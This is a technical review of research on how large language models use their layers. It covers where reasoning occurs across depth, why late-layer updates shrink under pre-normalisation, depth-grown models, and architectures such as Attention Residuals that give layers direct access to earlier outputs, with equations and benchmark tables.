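*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that abstract reasoning happens mainly in the middle layers, which turn information into rules, while the early and late layers preserve information and route it to where the model needs it.

They tested this with patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". For each layer, they trained a classifier to recognise the pattern from what that layer adds to the stream, then tested it on words that weren't in the training set. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where similar classifiers were worse at identifying the words. So the middle layers seem to represent the pattern separately from the words that fill it.

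Zhang, Shen and colleagues also removed attention heads from Gemma3-12B while it solved GSM8K problems. They ranked the heads by how strongly each seemed to combine information from several sources rather than preserve it, and found most of the combining heads in the middle layers. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the combining heads first. Removing heads at random did less harm, and removing the preserving heads first did the least.

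This is better evidence than the classifiers alone, but it doesn't rule out reasoning in late layers. Recognising ABBA requires no calculation, and the ranking of heads comes from only ten GSM8K questions. In some models, the combining heads were closer to the start than to the middle. Like Csordás and colleagues, the researchers also judged whole layers by how much skipping them changed what later layers add. This measure misses a late layer's direct effect on the answer.

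Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split hidden states into learned features and looked for features more active when a model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. In Qwen3 models, these features were most active in the last quarter of the layers, where the hidden-state vectors were also longest. Shrinking the longest vectors there to a tenth of their length hurt Qwen3-14B's reasoning far more than shrinking vectors chosen at random.

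But hidden states tend to get longer with depth whatever the model is doing, and longer states can make features look more active. The intervention is also hard to interpret. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so shrinking a state keeps its content but makes the next layers' additions much larger in comparison. This could disrupt any important token, whether or not late layers were contributing to reasoning there.

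### Working out an answer or passing it on

The two accounts are easier to compare on a task where the inputs and the result are distinct. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) traced prompts such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =" through GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers. In the logit lens, the two numbers appeared at the final token around layer 21 on average, always after an attention step. The correct sum appeared only around layers 35 to 40, though for smaller numbers it appeared as early as layer 26.

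On this evidence, late layers compute the sum from numbers that middle layers have gathered. However, the model may compute the sum before the lens can show it. The lens first showed the plus sign clearly at layer 37, but the model had evidently begun to use the operator long before then. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 14 with that from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%.

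In Mamidanna and colleagues' pruned model, the upper layers finished the sums without attending to the numbers again, which is firmer support for late computation. Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic results are compatible with this, at least in Qwen, where the deeper layers mattered most.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that in reasoning models, too, the probability of the final answer often rises sharply near the last layers. In the same paper, erasing the answer's direction from the hidden states of a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases on one logic test. The effect was largest in the late layers, but this would happen whether those layers were working out the answer or only carrying it to the output.

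Counting is a clearer case of models representing the right answer but not outputting it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), models had to count repeated words. A simple probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, and could still read it easily at the end. Yet three of the models tested settled on a wrong number at 85–93% of their depth. Larger Qwen models kept the correct answer once it emerged.

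Late layers can also replace an answer that was already leading. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes this in models that receive an image and a text that contradicts it. Some predictions first matched the image and then switched to the text in the late layers. Late changes also occurred when the final answer was right, so always reverting to the earlier prediction wouldn't solve the problem. In 89% of the correct answers to conflicting inputs, the late layers either moved the prediction further towards the image or left the balance between image and text unchanged.

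## Why late layers change the representation so little

In Llama 3.1 70B, most late layers make only small updates to the residual stream, and there are three possible explanations. Pre-normalisation may let the stream grow until no single layer can change it much. The training objective may reward small corrections to the probabilities. Or the computation may be spread over more layers in a deep network, so that each one does less. A new kind of normalisation would help only if the first explanation is right.

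### How the stream outgrows each update

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the growth of the stream from a simple model. Suppose that each of $n$ updates $u_k$ has length 1 and that their directions are random and independent. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \|u_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} u_j \cdot u_k.$$

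The first sum is $n$, and the products in the second sum average zero. The stream's length is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$, and the next update is $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long. An 80-layer model makes 160 updates at every token, so the stream's length is about 12.6. One more update would be about 8% as long as the stream and would turn it by 4.5 degrees. If all the updates pointed the same way, the stream would reach length 160 and the next update would be 0.6% as long.

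Csordás and colleagues explain why it is reasonable to start by assuming that all layers make updates of equal size. Each layer reads a normalised input, so before training the outputs of all layers have the same expected size. Training could make later layers' outputs larger by enlarging their weights, but weight decay penalises large weights.

The normalisation step can offset this penalty because it also multiplies each number in the vector by a learned factor, called a gain, and larger gains give a layer a larger input. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found that these gains grow with depth in 16 models from nine families, especially before the feed-forward steps. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the dimensions follow nearly the same rising curve. Srivastava and Kanan interpret this as a code for the layer's position, but larger gains would also help late layers keep up with the growing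 stream.

The simple model also doesn't match the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. It predicts a gradual fall in the relative size of an update, from 16% after 40 updates to 11% after 80 and 8% after 160. But Csordás and colleagues measured a fairly steady size in the first half of the layers, a sharp drop near the middle and a rise in the last few layers. Growth of the stream can make small late updates more likely, but it doesn't explain why the updates shrink so abruptly.

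### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that normalisation is the cause. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and found that removing most layers above the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which normalises the residual stream itself after each update (post-normalisation), deep layers mattered more than early ones.

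BERT also differs from the other models in its training task and in the test used, so a controlled experiment compared two versions of a 130-million-parameter Llama model, trained identically except for normalisation. With pre-normalisation, the deep layers had similar states and most could be removed with little loss in performance, whereas with post-normalisation this was true of removing the early layers. This is good evidence that normalisation affects which layers matter, at least in a small model.

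Their explanation concerns how each layer responds to its input. For a step $f$ that reads a normalised copy of the stream $x$, the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big] = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries a change in the stream through unaltered, and the second term is the layer's own response to that change. If the stream vector is ten times as long, a change of a given size alters its normalised copy only a tenth as much. The second term therefore shrinks as the stream vector grows, until the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

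For a whole network, Sun and colleagues bound the size of the derivative by

$$\prod_{l} \left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the stream's values at layer $l$, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Suppose that $A=1$, $B=0$ and $\sigma_l$ doubles at each layer from a starting value of 2. The first five layers bring the product to 2.31, and all further layers, however many there are, raise it only to 2.38. Extra layers would then be almost useless.

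This example assumes exponential growth, which is the upper limit of Sun and colleagues' estimate. Their formula for the variance doesn't sustain such growth, because it multiplies the variance by roughly $1 + 1/\sigma_l$ at each layer, and this factor approaches 1 as $\sigma_l$ increases. The variance then grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and the product above keeps rising. The argument still implies that later layers respond more weakly to their input, but not that extra layers stop having an effect.

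### Scaling down what late layers read

Sun and colleagues' remedy divides the normalised input to each layer by the square root of the layer's number:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x).$$

Layer 64 receives an input an eighth of the usual size. In the 130M model, shrinking the inputs this way reduced the variance at the last layer from about 175 to 25. It also made removing deep layers more damaging and the states of neighbouring layers more distinct.

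The remedy also improved predictions. In a 1B-parameter model, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71, and in a 7B model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. The gains shrank when the remedy was combined with another common method, which starts training with smaller output weights. Returning to post-normalisation would be harder, because training with it failed in all the paper's models above 130M parameters.

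A lower loss doesn't show that late layers do more, though, and the scaling has an awkward side effect. A smaller input usually produces a smaller output. In the simple model, let both updates in layer $l$ have length $1/\sqrt{l}$. After 80 layers, the stream's length is

$$\sqrt{2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{80}\right)} \approx 3.15.$$

With the remedy, the next update has length $1/\sqrt{81} \approx 0.11$, which is 3.5% of the stream's length. Without it, the figure would be 8%. The remedy slows the stream's growth, but it shrinks late updates by a larger factor, unless training enlarges them again. Srivastava and Kanan report something like this, since training adjusts the gains in models with the remedy to undo much of the scaling.

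### Growing a model from the middle

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the remedy makes models use more of their depth. They compared ordinary training, scaled normalisation and two methods that add layers during training, using models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 400 billion tokens.

The growing methods start by training a four-layer model. They then copy four layers, insert the copies in the middle and continue training. The 1.7B model reaches its full 24 layers after five such additions. MIDAS, the older method, copies a whole block of four layers. LIDAS, which Kapl and colleagues introduced, copies the four layers around the exact middle. The copies start out identical to the originals but can diverge during further training. Growing a model takes about 77% of the usual computation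 because the model is shallow for much of its training.

Kapl and colleagues used three diagnostics:

- Csordás and colleagues' depth score, which rises when later layers matter more.
- The overlap between the top five tokens in the tuned lens and in the final prediction.
- Accuracy when the model stops at a given layer and answers through the tuned lens.

In the 1.7B models, all three measures indicated that the grown models used more of their depth. On a task that requires looking up the value of a variable, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer. The model with scaled normalisation had a lower depth score than the ordinary model and its predictions settled earlier, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

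The 1.7B models scored as follows:

| Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Copying and variable lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Scaled normalisation | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models reasoned better at almost the same loss. But models with scaled normalisation also scored nearly ten points higher in the last column, while using less depth by all three diagnostics. Better results on such tasks therefore don't require greater use of late layers.

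Kapl and colleagues suggest that model size may explain why their findings differ from those of Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues trained a 7B model, but they measured how much each layer matters under their remedy only in the 130M model. The two groups also used different tests. Removing a layer affects the current token's prediction, while the depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so the remedy could raise one measure and lower the other.

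The grown models have the same normalisation and objective as the ordinary model, so they count against any claim that either one makes weak late layers inevitable. They may succeed because their top layers begin learning when there are few layers below them. Kapl and colleagues emphasise the copying, which they think encourages the model to repeat similar computations at different depths. Their experiments don't separate these two explanations. In the 360M models the effect was less consistent, and LIDAS did not raise the depth score on questions that chain several facts.

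### From 12 to 32 layers

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of depth by training models that differed only in their number of layers, using the best learning rate for each. They then replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best approximated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

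| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers thus produced only six more effective ones. The paper elsewhere gives the effective share in the 12-layer model as 75% rather than 100%. The variance at the last layer also rose with depth, and the derivatives of deeper layers came closer to the identity, as Sun and colleagues' account predicts.

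However, the threshold is high. A perplexity of 13.47 corresponds to a loss of 2.60 nats, so a layer counts only if replacing it raises the loss by at least about 0.26 nats. The 12-layer and 32-layer models differ in loss by less than 0.02 nats. If a deeper model spreads the same work evenly over more layers, fewer of them will pass a fixed threshold, whatever the normalisation. The result therefore fits the explanation from depth itself equally well.

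Muhtar and colleagues next tried to reduce the variance without changing the normalisation. They propose that the variance grows less when fewer parts of the model interact, which they call sparsity in a broad sense. Moderate weight decay, longer training texts and attention heads that share keys and values all lowered the variance and slightly increased the share of effective layers, each adding one or two in the 16-layer model.

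Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay stops late layers from compensating for the growth of the stream. If so, it is surprising that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the number of effective layers from 12 to 13 and lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83. Stronger weight decay reduced the variance further, but only 11 layers were effective at a setting of 1.0. Very long training texts led to a similar reversal, so low variance alone doesn't make layers useful.

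A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights, brought a larger improvement. The share of effective layers rose from 81% to 94%, and the variance fell by about two-thirds. But this model had 7 billion parameters in total, compared with 1 billion in the ordinary one, so the extra capacity may also have helped.

In a final experiment, Muhtar and colleagues increased the depth from 16 to 32 layers while keeping the model at 1.2 billion parameters. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell by half a point, and the share of effective layers dropped from 75% to 53%. With longer texts, more weight decay, shared keys and values, and a mixture of experts, the share returned to 75% and accuracy rose to more than four points above the 16-layer model's. A deeper model can therefore have many more effective layers under the same kind of normalisation, but the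 experiment doesn't establish that lower variance was the reason.

### Up to 512 layers

Srivastava and Kanan tested much deeper models, with 48 to 512 layers, that were narrow and had 18 to 111 million parameters. Two methods that restrain the growing stream made the loss worse beyond 96 layers, although they should have done best at these depths if that growth were the problem. These were Sun and colleagues' scaling and Peri-Norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each step. Ordinary pre-normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while training with post-normalisation failed from 192 layers onward. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth did not remove these problems.

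Their own method, LayerRoPE, improved almost steadily up to 512 layers and had the lowest loss at every depth. It replaces the separate gains in each layer with shared ones and multiplies them by

$$e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $l$ is the layer's number, counting from zero. (It also rotates the gains with depth, which helps less.) Sun and colleagues' remedy fixes the exponent at $-1/2$ and scales only what a layer reads. LayerRoPE learns separate exponents for what a layer reads and what it writes, and training made it read less and write more.

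As a result, the stream grew even more than usual. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its final variance was four times as large as with ordinary pre-normalisation and 14 times as large as with Sun and colleagues' method.

If updates grow with the stream, late updates need not be small relative to it. Suppose every update is 20% as long as the current stream and at a right angle to it. Each update then lengthens the stream by a factor of $\sqrt{1.04}$, so a stream of length 1 grows to 23 after 160 updates. That is longer than the 12.6 in the simple model, but the next update is still 20% of the stream's length rather than 8%.

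These experiments suggest that the size of a layer's output relative to the stream matters, rather than the stream's length alone. They also support a role for normalisation, since the methods differ mainly in how they rescale what layers read and write. However, we can't tell from a falling loss what the added layers do, and models this narrow may depend on depth differently from wider ones.

Sun and colleagues' scaling can also help at ordinary depths. In Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3B models, it raised average benchmark accuracy from 48.0% to 50.9%, while LayerRoPE reached 52.6%.

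### Training only on the answers

Csordás and colleagues tested the role of the training objective by changing which tokens a model learns to predict. Language models normally learn to predict every token, including many that nobody could guess. In "What is 37 times 512?", for example, the digits are nearly random, though they determine the answer. A model can at best assign the right probability to each possible digit in the question, which might lead it to use its late layers to refine those probabilities.

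They trained models with 244 million parameters on artificial mathematics problems, once on questions and answers and once on the answers alone. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly. MoEUT can therefore reuse later in the computation what it learns to do early on, whereas a standard transformer has to learn it separately in each layer.

They erased tokens' states at different layers, as they had done with Llama, to see how deep the useful computation went. Both designs used more of their layers for the answer when they weren't also trained to predict the question. MoEUT used much of its depth even when it was, so the objective and the architecture both seem to affect how much depth a model uses.

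They also tested the models on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Training only on the answers helped both models, but especially MoEUT. When the models were also trained on the questions, MoEUT did worse than the standard transformer despite using more of its depth, so using more layers is not enough to improve generalisation.

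This is the most direct evidence for the objective as an explanation, but it rests on erasing tokens in only four examples. Dropping the questions also makes the whole training signal come from the answers, so it changes more than the incentive to refine probabilities. Every model trained from scratch in this experiment used more depth for later steps of a calculation, even the standard transformer that learned to predict the questions. Training a model to predict unpredictable text therefore doesn't always prevent it from adapting its depth. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same kind of problem mostly didn't use more depth for later steps, perhaps because fine-tuning can't easily change behavior learned in the original training.

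### Other kinds of training

Hu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen 2.5 models also suggests that later training changes little. The table gives the layer where the effective depth ends on GSM8K, by each of their three measures. "Reasoning" refers to the versions trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
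| 14B base | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 14B reasoning | 30 | 39 | 44 |
| 32B base | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 46 | 58 | 60 |
| 32B reasoning | 42 | 55 | 58 |

The reasoning models reach each point slightly earlier than the instruction-tuned ones. If later training could easily override the original objective, we would expect larger differences. But all three versions start from the same weights and have the same architecture, and the reasoning models also learned by predicting the next token. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether late layers change the representation so little because of the normalisation, the depth or the original objective.

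Protein models offer a broader range of training objectives. *From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 models from seven families, which learn to predict the next amino acid, fill in hidden ones or reverse a process that gradually corrupts the sequence. The researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on other positions. In all seven families, some late layers had little effect, whatever the objective.

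In ESM2, a family of models that fill in hidden amino acids, the pattern was weak at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and strongest at 15 billion. The larger versions are deeper, which fits the explanation from depth, but they are also wider. In ProGen3, which uses a mixture of experts, the pattern did not get stronger with size, which is consistent with Muhtar and colleagues' results.

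In ESM3, which also learns from protein structure, the layers with the least effect were mostly at the beginning. All the models that don't predict tokens in order had a second group of layers with little effect near the beginning. Growth of the residual stream alone does not easily explain these weak early layers, because the stream's norm is smallest there.

### What depth alone would produce

If extra layers merely divide the same computation into smaller steps, the steps should shrink as a model gets deeper. The simple model of a growing stream also predicts smaller steps, but at a different rate. The $n$-th update turns the stream by an angle of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, in radians, so the average over a model with $N$ updates is

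$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Doubling the depth would then reduce the average angle by 29%. If the stream instead turned by a fixed total amount, doubling the depth would halve the average angle.

In Liu and colleagues' measurements of Pythia models, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, which is closer to the second prediction. Most of the middle layers also turned the stream by similar amounts, whereas the simple model predicts a steady decline. These results favour depth itself over the growth of the stream as the explanation, although the Pythia models also differ in width and real updates aren't independent.

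Depth can't explain why the updates suddenly shrink halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, because dividing the work among more layers would make them smaller everywhere. At about the same point, the updates stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it, which suggests that these layers begin a different kind of work. A shift to refining probabilities would fit both changes, so the drop favours the training objective as an explanation. But Kapl and colleagues' grown models, which gained layers during training, learned from the same objective and still used their late layers more, so the way a model reaches its final depth must matter as well.

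## Whether direct access to other layers improves integration

Kapl and colleagues made better use of late layers without changing how the layers are connected. Other researchers think the connections limit models, and the standard design does restrict the flow of information in two ways.

A layer's access to other layers' outputs has two limits, and removing one leaves the other in place. Within one token, a layer receives the earlier layers' outputs only as a sum, so it can't weight them separately. Across tokens, an early layer can't use what late layers computed at previous positions.

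Adding layer outputs together doesn't necessarily lose information. If layer 5 writes the country in one direction of the residual stream and layer 12 writes something else in another, a later layer can read either, and the stream has room for many such directions. The sum loses information only where outputs overlap. For example, if layer 5 adds (1, 0) and layer 12 adds (−1, 4), the total is (0, 4), and layer 5's 1 is gone. Only experiments can show how much the standard design loses this way.

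### Attention over layers

Chen and colleagues removed the first limit with Attention Residuals. Before every attention and feed-forward step, their model takes a weighted average of all earlier outputs at the same token. Let $v_0$ be the token's starting vector and $v_i$ the output of step $i$. The input to step $s$ is

$$x_s = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \alpha_{i \to s}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to s} = \frac{\exp\big(w_s \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{s-1} \exp\big(w_s \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

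The model learns one query vector $w_s$ for each step and uses it for every text. The weights still vary from token to token because they also depend on the outputs $v_i$. The model normalises these outputs before scoring them so that long vectors don't get large weights just because of their length. All the queries start at zero, so training begins with a plain average of the outputs.

Take a model with three layers of one step each, whose vectors have only two numbers. The first number records the country, and the second records something that layer 3 doesn't need. Layer 3 has the query (1.47, 0), so it favours outputs that contain the country:

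| Source | Output | Normalised | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 2.08 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 0.1 |

Layer 3 receives (0.8, 0.5). In a standard model it would receive (1, 5), where the first number, which represents the country, is much smaller than the second. If layer 1 had written (0, 1) at a token instead, all three scores would be zero and each source would get a third of the weight.

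This averaging could help with context even though it doesn't move information between tokens. A late attention head could read an early layer's output at "Italy" with less interference from what the layers in between added. The weights in a 16-layer model are compatible with this. Each step gave most weight to the step just before it, but attention steps drew on a wider range of earlier outputs than feed-forward steps did.

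Storing every output takes a lot of resources in large models that run across many processors. In the block version, the model adds up the outputs of several consecutive steps as usual and stores only the total. Each step can draw on the starting vector, the totals of the completed blocks and the partial total of its own block. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained has 54 steps in nine blocks, so no step draws on more than ten vectors. They measured an overhead of less than 4% in training and less than 2% in typical use.

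### Gains in loss and on benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared the designs at five model sizes. At the largest size, which uses 528 million parameters per token, the loss was 1.719 with standard connections, 1.693 with the block version and 1.692 with the full version. They estimate that a standard model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version. They chose the training settings to suit the standard model, which makes the comparison conservative.

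They then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored as follows with each design:

| Benchmark | Standard | Block version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 76.3 | 78.0 |
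| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.2 | 52.2 |

Chen and colleagues consider the large gains on multi-step tasks consistent with late layers retrieving earlier results and building on them. But GSM8K and BBH, which also require several steps, improved less than TriviaQA. The largest gain in the table, on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to about 15 more correct answers out of 198 questions.

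### Earlier and rival designs

DenseFormer, an earlier design, also lets each layer read all previous outputs, but its learned weights are the same for every text. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of 16-layer models, DenseFormer had a loss of 1.767, no better than the standard model's 1.766, while Attention Residuals reached 1.737. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights need to depend on the text. However, their own design had a loss of 1.749 with fixed weights, which kept more than half of its gain over the standard model.

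Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several, often four. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them in learned proportions. Each layer still receives sums, but different layers can keep information in separate streams. A later version, mHC, restricts the mixing to keep training stable. In the same comparison, it reached 1.747, almost matching block Attention Residuals at 1.746, but it needs more memory traffic.

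*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats all these designs as ways to store and retrieve layer outputs. Its own design keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a fixed-size memory that each layer can query. This design had lower perplexity than a standard model, mHC and Attention Residuals at both 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

### Diffuse weights and later variants

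A layer with direct access to earlier layers' outputs may still spread its weight over several of them. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) found this when the sources were running sums of layer updates. The sums after layers 19 and 20, for example, differ only by layer 20's updates, so they get similar scores. In the deep layers of a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 with running sums but stayed near 0.6 when the sources were the individual layers' updates.

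This problem applies to Luo and colleagues' reconstruction of Attention Residuals. The full version Chen and colleagues describe already uses separate outputs. Weights with a maximum of 0.2 also aren't close to uniform, since 28 equal weights would each be below 0.04.

The table gives perplexity for models trained with standard connections and with two kinds of source, grouped into blocks:

| Parameters | Standard | Running sums | Changes |
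|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 1 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.6 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

At the two larger sizes, running sums did worse than the standard design. Luo and colleagues' method differs from the running-sum version in two ways. It uses sharper weights, and it adds the selected changes to the ordinary stream instead of replacing the stream with a weighted average. Sharper weights may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement. The 7.6-billion-parameter models were also trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, so the comparison mostly shows which design learns faster early in training.

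In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in longer training runs. They make four versions of each stored output. One is the original, and the other three blend in outputs at up to 3, 7 or 11 preceding tokens. Each version has its own weights over layers. On average, a standard model needed 1.58 times as much computation to reach the same loss, compared with 1.35 times for Attention Residuals and 1.30 times for mHC. Models with 28 billion parameters averaged 44.6 over 12 benchmarks with standard connections, 49.4 with Attention Residuals and 52.4 with the new design.

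Much of the new design's gain over Attention Residuals seems to come from mixing nearby tokens. In a smaller model, the loss was 1.867 with Attention Residuals and 1.847 with the new design. Without the mixing, the new design's loss rose to 1.862, even though each layer could still select among earlier outputs in four different ways. So the new design does bring in more context, but largely by adding another route between neighbouring tokens.

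### Use in large released models

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest released model with Attention Residuals. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, but that figure reflects all the changes in architecture, data and training.

Yandex tested the method separately before it built Alice AI, whose weights it released in November 2026. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the model has 80 billion parameters and 48 layers, grouped into blocks of four. In trials with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised scores by 4.9 points on GSM8K and about 3 points on MMLU-Pro. A change in how the attention layers store earlier tokens lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points.

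In a larger test, Yandex compared its old and new architectures by training models on 2 trillion tokens. The average benchmark score rose from 66.95 to 68.61 with the new architecture. Scores for programming and exam reasoning improved most, while the mathematics score fell slightly, from 72.77 to 72.07. The new architecture included other changes besides Attention Residuals, so the test doesn't isolate their effect.

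### Whether added layers become more useful

If direct access helps models use their depth, adding layers should pay off more. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, tested this by training ten designs at a fixed size of about 400 million parameters. They varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones and tuned the learning rate for each design. Three of the designs had the following losses:

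| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The standard model got worse as it became deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers. A narrower model uses fewer parameters for its vocabulary and has more left for its layers, but the pattern also held when Wang and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters in the layers. Models that changed only the normalisation, including those with Sun and colleagues' scaling, did not consistently improve with depth.

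The versions that suit large models benefited less clearly from depth. Block Attention Residuals did best with 20 layers (2.715) and worse with 32 (2.730). mHC did best with 24 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, full Attention Residuals still gained from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did.

Wang and colleagues also measured layer use directly and found that the representations in the standard model's deep layers became increasingly alike. Layers continued to make distinct changes in models with full Attention Residuals or hyper-connections. This is good evidence that direct access makes additional layers more useful, but those layers could be refining probabilities rather than taking in more context.

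### Better integration or easier training

A design can lower the loss because it is easier to train. In Chen and colleagues' standard model, the earliest layers received disproportionately large gradients. With Attention Residuals, gradients were more even across the layers, and the outputs no longer grew steadily with depth. *ANCRe* (2026) argues that the arrangement of residual connections alone can exponentially change how fast a model converges.

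The number of sources also matters little. In Luo and colleagues' 220-million-parameter model, standard connections gave a perplexity of 38.71. Using two sources lowered it to 37.44, and using seven lowered it to 36.92. Two sources therefore provided about 70% of the improvement, which suggests that the main benefit doesn't come from picking out particular layers.

However, some results are hard to explain by easier training alone. When Chen and colleagues let each step read only the last eight outputs and the starting vector, the loss was 1.764, almost the same as in the standard model. Access to distant layers therefore seems necessary for most of the gain, although the restricted model may also have done worse because its input no longer included older outputs at all.

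In *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, Li, Shang and Luo (2026) tested whether trained models need weights that fit the particular text. They recorded the weights a model used, then reran the model with weights from another text. This raised the loss by 1.91 nats in MUDDPythia-1.4B, which mixes the outputs of different layers separately for queries, keys, values and the residual stream. Shuffling the weights among tokens raised the loss by 2.96 nats.

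These losses are very large, so MUDDPythia clearly relies on choosing different layers for different tokens. But they don't measure how much it gained from this ability, because a model trained with weights matched to each token may fail badly when given unfamiliar ones. In FeatureGate, which only makes each layer's update stronger or weaker, fixed weights for each layer worked almost as well as the original ones. A design can therefore produce weights that vary with the text without making much use of the variation.

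During the development of Alice AI, loss on held-out training data predicted the benchmark rankings poorly, so lower loss isn't a reliable guide even to benchmark scores. One could test whether direct access improves contextual integration by repeating Kawada and Kellis's experiments on two models that differ only in their connections. If the model with Attention Residuals recovered more of a supplied number after a late patch at the answer position, its late layers would be taking in more context.

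### Feeding late states back

None of these designs lets an early layer read what late layers computed at previous tokens. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined a case where this could matter by giving models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt in one pass, a model has to identify John Lennon and then retrieve his wife's name.

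"Hopping Too Late" found that, on two-step prompts, models usually identify the person in the first step in the early layers and take the second step in later ones. If the fact needed for the second step is stored only in earlier layers, the model has already passed those layers by the time it needs the fact. To test this, the study took a token's state from a later layer and ran the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. For up to 66% of the prompts that a model had completed wrongly, at least one such insertion produced the right answer.

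This result suggests that models often have the information they need but can't use it in the remaining layers. However, a prompt counted as a success if any of many combinations of layers worked, so a fixed connection from late to early layers would probably correct fewer answers. The inserted state also goes through some layers twice, and this extra processing might help by itself. In Lepori and colleagues' similar experiment with "bank", random changes to the state helped far less, which is some evidence against that explanation.

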